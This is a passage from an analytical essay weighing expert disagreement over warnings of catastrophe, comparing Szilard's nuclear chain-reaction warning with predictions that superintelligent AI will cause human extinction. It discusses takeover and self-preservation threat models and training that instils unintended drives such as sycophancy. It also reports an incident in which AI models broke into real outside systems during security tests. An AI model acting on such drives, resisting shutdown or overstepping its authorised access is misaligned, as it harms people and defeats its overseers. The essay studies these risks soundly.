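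Yudkowsky complains about "inescapable reference classes" such as people who think the world's fate depends on them. He has a point, because anyone who discovers a real danger to the world joins that class by drawing the conclusion. Membership is a fair reason to start with low odds, but using it again to discount the argument after weighing it would count membership twice. Yudkowsky goes too far, though, when he recommends taking the physical logic at face value with no adjustment. In the same essay he applied this to Drexler's nanotechnology, writing that Drexler would not have been "randomly lucky when it turns out to work". He gave no date, so the claim hasn't failed, but it hasn't come true in the thirteen years since.

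Doubters belong to reference classes too. A physicist who dismisses a warning resembles Harrington, who told readers in 1940 not to worry about uranium, but also resembles those who correctly doubted the chemists who announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature.

### Questions for both sides

How much weight experts' doubt deserves depends most on whether they have studied the argument. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student found that many loud critics of a warning had plainly not considered the case they were attacking. The student gives more weight to people who clearly have relevant expertise and know the other side's arguments, and less to people who agree with a close associate. The student also looks for sceptics who concede part of the warning, since people seldom grant the other side a point without reason.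 People who give warnings deserve the same scrutiny. Szilard, for example, responded to criticism by giving up on water as a moderator after hearing Placzek's objection. Someone who can't state the best objection to their own warning, or has never changed anything in response to one, has probably not faced much serious criticism.

A specific objection should lower confidence more than the remark that bold ideas usually fail, because anyone who started from low prior odds has already allowed for that. Ten experts who make the remark are all citing the same base rate. Someone warning of catastrophe can be just as vague by saying that experts have been wrong before, which is also a base rate, usually cited without the number of expert judgments behind it.

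Someone can be an expert in a technology without being good at forecasting it. Goldman judges experts by their track record of answers that others can later check, and a specialist may have thousands of these about how nuclei behave but none about when someone will build a machine. Frisch and Peierls, for example, did much better on the physics of a uranium bomb than on how long it would take to make one. Asking both the specialists and those who warn of catastrophe for old forecasts with dates and probabilities would help, but many on each side will have none. That is a reason to trust both sides less about timing, though it doesn't undermine what the specialists say about the science.

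Experts' interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. In a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which Goldman cites, Mark Friedberg and colleagues found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may arise because companies choose to study their more promising drugs, but a company's favourable verdict is still weaker evidence. The makers of CFCs also had a financial interest in a favourable verdict in 1974. People who warn of danger may have interests too, since they may gain attention, grants or a sense of importance. Testimony against one's own interest is stronger evidence from either side, as when biologists who had worked on mirror cells gave up the work.

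A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders because the field's funding depends on it. Outsiders who ask for a second opinion will hear the same exaggeration from another researcher, so a shared interest also makes experts' opinions less independent.

Finally, a poll of experts partly reflects who was chosen, or chose, to join the group. The student who wrote about AI risk notes that safety researchers are self-selected to worry about the subject, and may become biased once they work on it. If only people who find a danger plausible study it, most of them will believe in it whether or not the argument is good. But people who build a technology are self-selected too, since few would spend a career on something they expected to end in disaster.

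The most informative panel would be people chosen for their knowledge before anyone knew their opinions, then asked to find mistakes in the prediction. Relman's first consultations about mirror bacteria came closer to this than the later list of signatories did.

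## Are confident predictions of extinction from AI justified?

The warning now most often compared to Szilard's comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, everyone will die. Soares, the president of MIRI, told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that building superhuman AI soon, using "anything remotely like modern methods", would be a death sentence.

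The prediction is conditional, as Szilard's conviction was before 1939, so it doesn't depend on whether or when anybody builds such a machine. Yudkowsky is close to certain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists his estimate as above 95 per cent.

### The steps of the argument

Soares's argument has five main steps, and the grounds for them differ in kind.

| Step | Main grounds |
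|---|---|
| Developers grow AI systems without understanding how they work inside | Observation |
| AI will keep improving until it far surpasses people | Extrapolation of a trend |
| Training gives AI drives that nobody intended | Observation of present systems, and theory |
| Small departures from what developers want will become large ones once AI is more capable | Analogy with human evolution, and theory |
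| An AI that doesn't care about people will kill them while pursuing its own ends | Theory |

Companies make a modern AI by feeding huge amounts of data through a process that gradually adjusts the system until it predicts the data well. Engineers write the code for this process but not the resulting system, and they mostly can't say how that system works. Soares gave examples of what happens when companies try to correct an AI's behavior. When an OpenAI model flattered users too much, the company instructed it to stop, which by his account largely failed. When Elon Musk thought his company's model, Grok, was too "woke", retraining led it to call itself Hitler.

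For the third step, Soares cited conversations in which AI systems encouraged people who were losing touch with reality. The systems did this even though their makers had told them not to, and even though, when asked what to do about such a person, they sensibly answer that the person should get some sleep. Greenberg suggested a simpler explanation, that the systems were pleasing users because training had rewarded them for it. Soares agreed that the line was blurry. The difference matters because developers can change what they reward, but if training tends to produce a rough substitute for whatever they reward, changing the reward will only produce a different substitute.

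The fourth step relies on evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet and fatty food helped early humans do this by leading them to eat well. Once people could make any food they liked, they made fast food, and they also invented birth control. An observer of early humans would have seen creatures that seemed devoted to reproducing, and would have had few clues to how they would behave when they had more choices.

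Soares concludes that good behaviour in training is almost no evidence that an AI cares about what its makers want, because an AI with odd drives that happen to lead to the same behaviour there would also behave well. The likelihood ratio is about 1, and only the cases where an AI goes wrong help to tell the two apart. He is right about training, but his point is weaker for AI in use. Users put these systems into situations that no trainer planned, and an AI with odd drives should go wrong there more often than one without them. Greenberg thought the newer models were under better control than the older ones, which is some evidence for the hopeful view. But no situation so far has given an AI far more power than people have, and, as with uranium, measurements below a threshold may show little about what happens above it.

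The analogy between natural selection and AI training also has limits, and Soares accepts that the two processes differ. Developers can, to some extent, question an AI, examine its inner workings and start again with a different design, none of which was possible in human evolution. Human drives also departed only partly from reproduction, since most people still want children. The analogy therefore better supports the claim that an AI's drives will differ from the intended ones than the claim that they will differ so much that nobody survives.

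Soares said least about the fifth step. If AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, people tend to die as a side effect. Some researchers who take the danger of an AI takeover seriously doubt that everyone would die. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, guesses that if AI did take over, about half of the people then alive would die, with around a 25 per cent chance of human extinction.

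Few people dispute the first step, and the second affects only whether anyone will build a superintelligence. If each of the other three steps has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability of all three is 0.73. To reach 0.95, each would need a probability above 0.98. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that there are other ways to reach the same disaster. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes one, in which AI does exactly what its users want and some of them want to kill a great many people. This raises the total risk but doesn't make extinction nearly certain.

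### Szilard as a precedent

One lesson Yudkowsky and Soares draw from the story of Szilard and Fermi, on the If Anyone Builds It website, is that even a renowned expert's intuition can be wrong about a drastic change. They wonder whether the idea of a nuclear chain reaction felt crazy to Fermi just because its consequences would be so great, and they point out that nature does nothing to prevent events with great consequences. This removes a bad reason to doubt warnings of catastrophe, but it isn't evidence for any particular warning.

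Fermi's defenders point out that the Earth had not already exploded. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can always find arguments at least that plausible against true claims. This reply has the same limit, because people can also find such arguments for false claims, as Ehrlich did with his famine forecasts.

The strongest part of Szilard's case in 1939 was that he could test its doubtful step in an afternoon. The parallel with AI is weakest here, because nobody knows of a comparable test for how a superhuman AI would behave. The experts' disagreement is also different. In 1939 most physicists doubted that anyone would soon make the technology work, while most AI specialists expect powerful AI and disagree about what it would do.

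In this respect, the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a closer precedent for AI than the chain reaction. The physicists at Los Alamos expected the bomb to work and wanted to know whether it would also destroy the world. They could calculate the answer from well-tested laws. No one can yet make such a calculation for AI, either to confirm the danger or to rule it out.

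### Disagreement in an immature field

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares treat expert disagreement as a sign that AI is an immature field. They guess that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a global catastrophe. Three researchers shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that began the modern AI boom. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn about superintelligence, and the third, Yann LeCun, dismisses the warning.

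AI companies can grow more capable systems without settling how the systems work, so the immaturity of the field is not reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that immaturity usually is, since physicists who are still arguing about the basic properties of matter cannot build an atomic bomb. But they ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs without that understanding. Nobody would be comforted by disagreement among scientists if two thirds of the most honoured ones warned that the radiation might kill distant civilians and the rest called the idea ridiculous.

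This is a good reason not to take much comfort from the doubters, but it adds little to the case for extinction, whose proponents admit that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis. If a field is too immature for us to trust its specialists' reassurances, it is probably also too immature for anyone to forecast its outcome with 95 per cent confidence. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also matches an early stage of AI research with a late stage of nuclear physics. Physicists disagreed about atomic bombs in 1939, and they came to agree because they measured neutrons and separated isotopes.

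Nielsen reached a similar view after several months of reading and conversation. He believes the risk is real and serious, but thinks it is a mistake to expect a decisive argument for or against it. The evidence forced physicists to agree that time runs slower for moving clocks, whereas on AI he sees two tribes in which few people change their minds about anything large unless their friends do. He doesn't blame them, because the problem is so hard that he thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. He also warns against confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution", a mistake he noticed in the predictions of disaster he had absorbed as a teenager.

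### What AI researchers think

The best-known evidence on researchers' opinions comes from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report the results of the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 researchers (15 per cent) took part, all of whom had published in leading AI venues.

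Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction. The first asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The second added "within the next 100 years", and the median was again 5 per cent. The third asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. But losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the third answer should be no higher than the first. The analysts asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland made a similar mistake. A vivid cause seems to make people raise their estimates.

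The averages, between 14 and 19 per cent, were higher than the medians because a minority gave large numbers. Near-certainty was rare, and only about one in ten respondents put the chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes from human-level AI, such as extinction, at 25 per cent or more. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group still put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more.

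*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, drew attention to the survey's connections with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics say this focus distracts from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the suspicion that people worried about AI were more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

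This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it raises another problem. People who have hardly thought about a question have no considered estimate to report, and 5 per cent may just be a number that sounds small. Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, and his colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of the threat from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. AI Impacts itself treats the answers to its survey as rough, but correctly claims that they disprove the common assertion that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

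Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey by a team at University College London, which asked AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use and 8.8 per cent for misinformation. Karanam calls this a corrective to the hype about extinction. But the two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. A further 4 per cent named the alignment and control of AI, which are central to the book's argument.

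Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs that divide researchers. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners could always switch off, and people in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

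Field also found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, and the case for extinction depends heavily on it. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Perhaps learning more would worry them, in which case their doubt deserves little weight. But people who find a theory implausible seldom learn its vocabulary, so the same pattern would appear if the theory were wrong.

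### Forecasters who heard both sides

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people whose past forecasts had been unusually accurate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 90 per cent. The two groups debated at length but hardly changed their estimates.

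The institute then tried a longer exchange. In April and May 2023 it gave 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters, eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100, and the median worried participant gave a 25 per cent chance. By the end the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to the danger after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, a reason that did not come from the sceptics.

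Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so the sceptics had not simply failed to study the case. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others, such as the large mammals of most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the worried group 40 per cent, to AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery.

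Neither group was a fair sample. Open Philanthropy staff and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the worried participants, and Open Philanthropy paid for the project and was already funding work on AI risk. Still, the exchange is hard to reconcile with the view that the doubters would be convinced if they looked at the argument.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's short-term questions to be resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

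| What AI achieved | Probability given by specialists | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual outcome between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. They aren't independent, because all four outcomes reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. The true ratio is probably closer to three or four.

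This evidence is about the speed of progress, so it bears only indirectly on extinction. It should make the sceptics less sure that change will be slow, which was one of their reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't show whose view of extinction to trust.

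### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts answered in three rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. They put the chance that AI pursuing goals people didn't intend would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17 per cent if organizations carry on as they are, and 9 per cent if organizations take affordable precautions. These figures are much higher than the tournament's because the survey counted anything that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe. Even with precautions, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including false information, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each risk may deserve that, but experts may also be reluctant to give lower figures.

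Only one of the recent surveys comes close to the conditional question that Yudkowsky and Soares are answering. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel for the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10 per cent if AI by then can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. So even when asked to assume something like the book's second step, the median expert thought the disaster unlikely. But the scenario stops short of superintelligence, so some of the remaining gap between the experts and the book may be doubt that AI would go much further.

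The table sets these figures beside the earlier ones. The outcomes differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Who, and when | Outcome | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the long exchange, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel if progress is slow, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
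| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power from AI | 5% or 10% |
| Expert panel if progress is rapid, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
| Worried group in the long exchange, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| People at a 2026 meeting on existential risk | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

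The last row comes from 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who attended the Summit on Existential Security. The organizers had chosen people who already thought such risks were worth devoting their careers to, but only nine of the 59 gave a figure of 70 per cent or more. One of them put extinction itself below 10 per cent and thought a permanent loss of human control much more likely. In March 2026, Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three of those five points to AI.

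People who agree with Yudkowsky are therefore a small minority even among those who are worried about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, at 99.9 per cent and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at more than 80. It lists Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard way of training AI from human ratings, at 46 per cent and Bengio at 20. It lists Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50. Both figures may be right if the lower one is Hinton's estimate after allowing for the people who disagree with him. He would then be a real example of someone keeping two credences, as Lewis recommended.

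### Yudkowsky's record on AI

Someone who can't judge Yudkowsky's argument may want to know how his earlier forecasts turned out. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel concluded that the record was mixed at best. Besides the 1999 nanotechnology forecast, Garfinkel cited Yudkowsky's belief in 2001 that his small team could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

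Garfinkel's most relevant example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write a program clever enough to rewrite itself, which would soon transform the world. He thought this would take little computing power. Hanson argued that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have since been central to progress. Hanson also praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

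Yudkowsky recalls that by the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at about 50 per cent. Garfinkel thinks this was higher than the arguments of the time justified, because they depended on AI becoming vastly more capable very suddenly. Many researchers no longer find that assumption convincing.

Soares's current case starts with AI systems that companies grow in data centres and can't understand, whereas the 2008 scenario didn't require a data centre. A conclusion that survives while its premises change may be robust, because several independent arguments support it, or it may be one that its defenders would have reached whatever the evidence. We can't tell which from the record, but it is a reason to ask how Yudkowsky's confidence could rise from about 50 per cent to more than 95 while he was replacing parts of the argument.

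Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject and said that anybody who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. People who never make bold claims have no bad forecasts to criticize. He also thought it significant that many thoughtful people had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually innovative without having credences that deserve unusual weight. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident and proposed correcting for this instead of ignoring him, so even he did not think people should adopt Yudkowsky's number. Garfinkel's own estimate for this century was in the low to middle single digits, which he called extremely high by any ordinary standard.

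In a footnote, Garfinkel considered deferring to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He thought this better than deferring to one person, but warned that self-selection may lead such a group to overestimate the risk. Self-selection also affects which arguments get published. If worried people spend years developing the case and unconvinced people spend an afternoon on it, the published arguments will favour the worry even if it is mistaken. The remedy is to pay capable sceptics to spend longer on the question. The 2023 exchange did this, and its sceptics remained sceptical.

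### What recent evidence has tested

Of the five steps, the second has the most new evidence. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November METR estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

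Some critics of the book's position accept that progress is fast. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, because rare errors are so hard to remove. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, and wanted to keep it from controlling critical systems on its own. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expecting AI to keep improving quickly and taking seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. METR's tasks have mostly been checkable, so their trend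 may be a weaker guide to AI's power over the world than the doubling time suggests. The trend could also break, as von Foerster's well-fitting curve did when conditions changed.

Developers have also begun to see unintended harmful behaviour, which is relevant to the third step. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

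These incidents support Soares's claim that training doesn't reliably give developers what they want. They are weaker evidence of the "alien drives" he spoke of in the interview, because the models were carrying out a task that people had given them, with too little regard for the harm. An AI could do enormous damage that way without any strange purpose of its own, so the incidents may suggest a different route to disaster from the one in the book. They also show that a developer can detect such behaviour in present systems, though perhaps not in one clever enough to conceal it.

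The fourth and fifth steps haven't yet been tested directly, because no AI has become so much more capable than people that its drives could prevail over everyone else's wishes. Theory and an analogy alone don't justify a credence above 95 per cent in extinction, even if the other three steps are certain.

Uncertainty about the argument also counts against extreme confidence that AI will not cause extinction. Suppose a sceptic gives the argument a one in twenty chance of being sound. If the chance of extinction from superintelligence is 95 per cent when the argument is sound and one in a thousand otherwise, the sceptic should put the overall chance at 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5 per cent. Both sides expect powerful AI this century, so someone who puts the chance at 0.12 per cent, as the 2023 sceptics did, must think the argument has less than one chance in several hundred of being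 sound. Few objections to the argument seem strong enough to justify that.

The two sides may not move much closer in the next few years. The 22 participants in the 2023 exchange looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could act on its own in the world and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides.

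## What does a plausible but disputed warning justify doing?

People who can't agree on how likely a disaster is still have to decide what to do about it. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard as saying that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science but differed from the start over "principles of action in the face of the approaching war". Both tried to be conservative, but for Fermi that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and for Szilard it meant preparing for one.

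Playing down a possible disaster keeps a scientist from announcing something false, which is a good aim when publishing a result. Assuming the worst makes more sense when deciding whether to prepare, if preparing takes little money or effort, because it keeps people from being unprepared. Spending more money or effort is justified when the disaster is more likely or would be worse.

### A threshold for acting

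Suppose a disaster has a probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction e of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C for certain and still expect to lose p(1 − e)L. The precaution is worth taking if C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

This rule does not require the disaster to be more likely than not. The table applies it to three invented precautions against a loss of 1,000.

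| Precaution | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Moderate | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Drastic | 400 | 95% | 42% |

The last column compares each precaution with doing nothing, but someone who can choose among all three options should also compare the precautions with each other. The drastic precaution costs 350 more than the moderate one and prevents another 450 of loss, so it is the better choice only if the probability of disaster is above 350/450, or 78 per cent. Two people who put that probability at 20 and 70 per cent should therefore both choose the moderate precaution, and they don't need to agree on the probability to do so. Anyone who wants the drastic one has to show that the disaster is very likely and answer the experts who think otherwise.

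What a disputed warning justifies also depends on who pays for acting on it. In October 1939 Szilard asked W. F. Barrett, director of research at the Union Carbon and Carbide Company, to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite so that he could measure how many neutrons it absorbed. He would have returned it undamaged. Barrett answered that he was a gambling man himself, but that Szilard was asking him "to gamble with the stockholders' money", and the company would only sell the graphite. The loan would have cost the world almost nothing, but the company would have borne all of that small cost and received only a tiny share of the benefit. The warning therefore had to be far more likely to be true before lending made sense for the company.

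### Where the rule breaks down

The rule gives strange answers when the stakes have no clear limit. Take a programme that costs $1 billion and would remove one per cent of the risk of human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, the programme is worth its cost whenever the probability of extinction is above about one in 80,000. If the loss also includes 10¹⁶ possible future people, the threshold falls to about one in 100 billion. Nobody can tell whether an untested argument deserves a credence of one in 100 billion or one in a quadrillion, so the decision depends on an arbitrary number.

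Precautions can also do harm, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose there is a probability q that the precaution itself brings about a disaster just as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The condition becomes

p > (q + C/L) / e

When L is enormous, C/L is close to zero, so the cost hardly matters and the decision depends on whether p is greater than q/e. In the extinction example, a one in 10,000 chance that the programme causes extinction raises the threshold from one in 100 billion to one in 100. Very large stakes therefore don't settle the matter in favour of acting. People proposing a precaution have usually thought much harder about the probability of the catastrophe than about the probability that the precaution causes one.

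### Why ten per cent is not Pascal's Wager

Yudkowsky has spent his career warning about extinction, but he rejects Pascalian reasoning, which justifies acting on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* he writes that anyone who plans a life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. A person who panicked at every 0.01 per cent chance of something enormous would find dozens of them and have no attention left for a large probability. He also argues that if a danger has only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, some other danger should have a better chance and deserve the effort instead.

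This last argument depends on the world having larger dangers to work on, as Yudkowsky believes it does. He doesn't object to giving one more dollar to a big project just because the dollar may barely change the odds of success. He calls the reasoning Pascalian only if the whole project has a tiny chance of mattering.

Ten per cent is well outside this range. In a comment under the essay, the writer, apparently Yudkowsky, calls ten per cent "much too high to drop from a major strategic calculation", though he is usually willing to drop a one-time chance of 0.1 per cent. He says that if an asteroid had a ten per cent chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would keep working on AI and warn loudly about the asteroid on the side.

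The word "one-time" matters because a cut-off depends on how someone divides up a risk. A danger with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year always falls below the cut-off when judged one year at a time, but it has about a 9.5 per cent chance of happening over a century. Another commenter suggested calling a probability Pascalian only when it is too small for anyone to assert meaningfully. This seems the better test, since it explains why people sensibly insure against house fires, whose probability insurers can measure, but may ignore an equally small probability that someone has guessed.

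### The precautionary principle

Governments have adopted a different rule for disputed dangers, the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This modest claim follows from the threshold rule, which does not require certainty. Stronger versions of the principle would prohibit an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

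The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every possible course, including the precaution itself. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people. Vaccinating Americans against swine flu in 1976 was a precaution, but it carried its own risk. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, he kept a narrower rule of guarding against the worst case while considering the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates.

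Defenders of the principle can reply that delay is usually reversible and catastrophe is not. That is a good reason to hold off making mirror bacteria, since humanity loses little by waiting and could still make them later. The argument was less help to Szilard, who thought that going ahead and waiting might both be irreversible, because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first if physicists elsewhere waited.

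### Keeping the neutrons secret

Szilard's first precaution was secrecy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces the plan to 1935, when Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Secrecy can hurt scientists, who build their careers on being first. So when he tried to organize it in the spring of 1939, he proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish the date, and ask the editors to delay printing. He later suggested paying young physicists who were not yet established to hold back their work.

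This nearly succeeded. The leading British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and so did a rival American group in Washington. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate. Joliot's group in Paris was the main holdout.

The French had several reasons to refuse. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. When the cable arrived, the plan looked like the project of two refugees on the edge of American physics. Joliot believed in open science, and his team needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than bombs. They had also read a news release that wrongly credited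 the Washington group with the French team's result, so they thought the secret was already out. Early in April, Joliot cabled that he had studied the question and wanted to publish.

His group's next paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government, and in Germany two groups of scientists wrote to government ministries. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a secret German meeting on fission took place on 29 April, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately. Weart judges that the plan very nearly succeeded and then "failed disastrously".

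Fermi and Bohr had argued that secrecy was futile anyway, and they were probably right about the neutron results. Ord notes that once Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer knew of fission, they each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Keeping quiet about something that several people are about to discover prevents very little, so e in the threshold rule was small. A single laboratory could also defeat the plan by publishing.

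Secrecy worked better in 1940, when the results were harder to reproduce. After Fermi and Anderson measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure to himself. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the Columbia physics department, took Szilard's side and the figure stayed out of print. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner to delay his paper on plutonium. By the summer, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was screening American papers on fission, with no government involvement.

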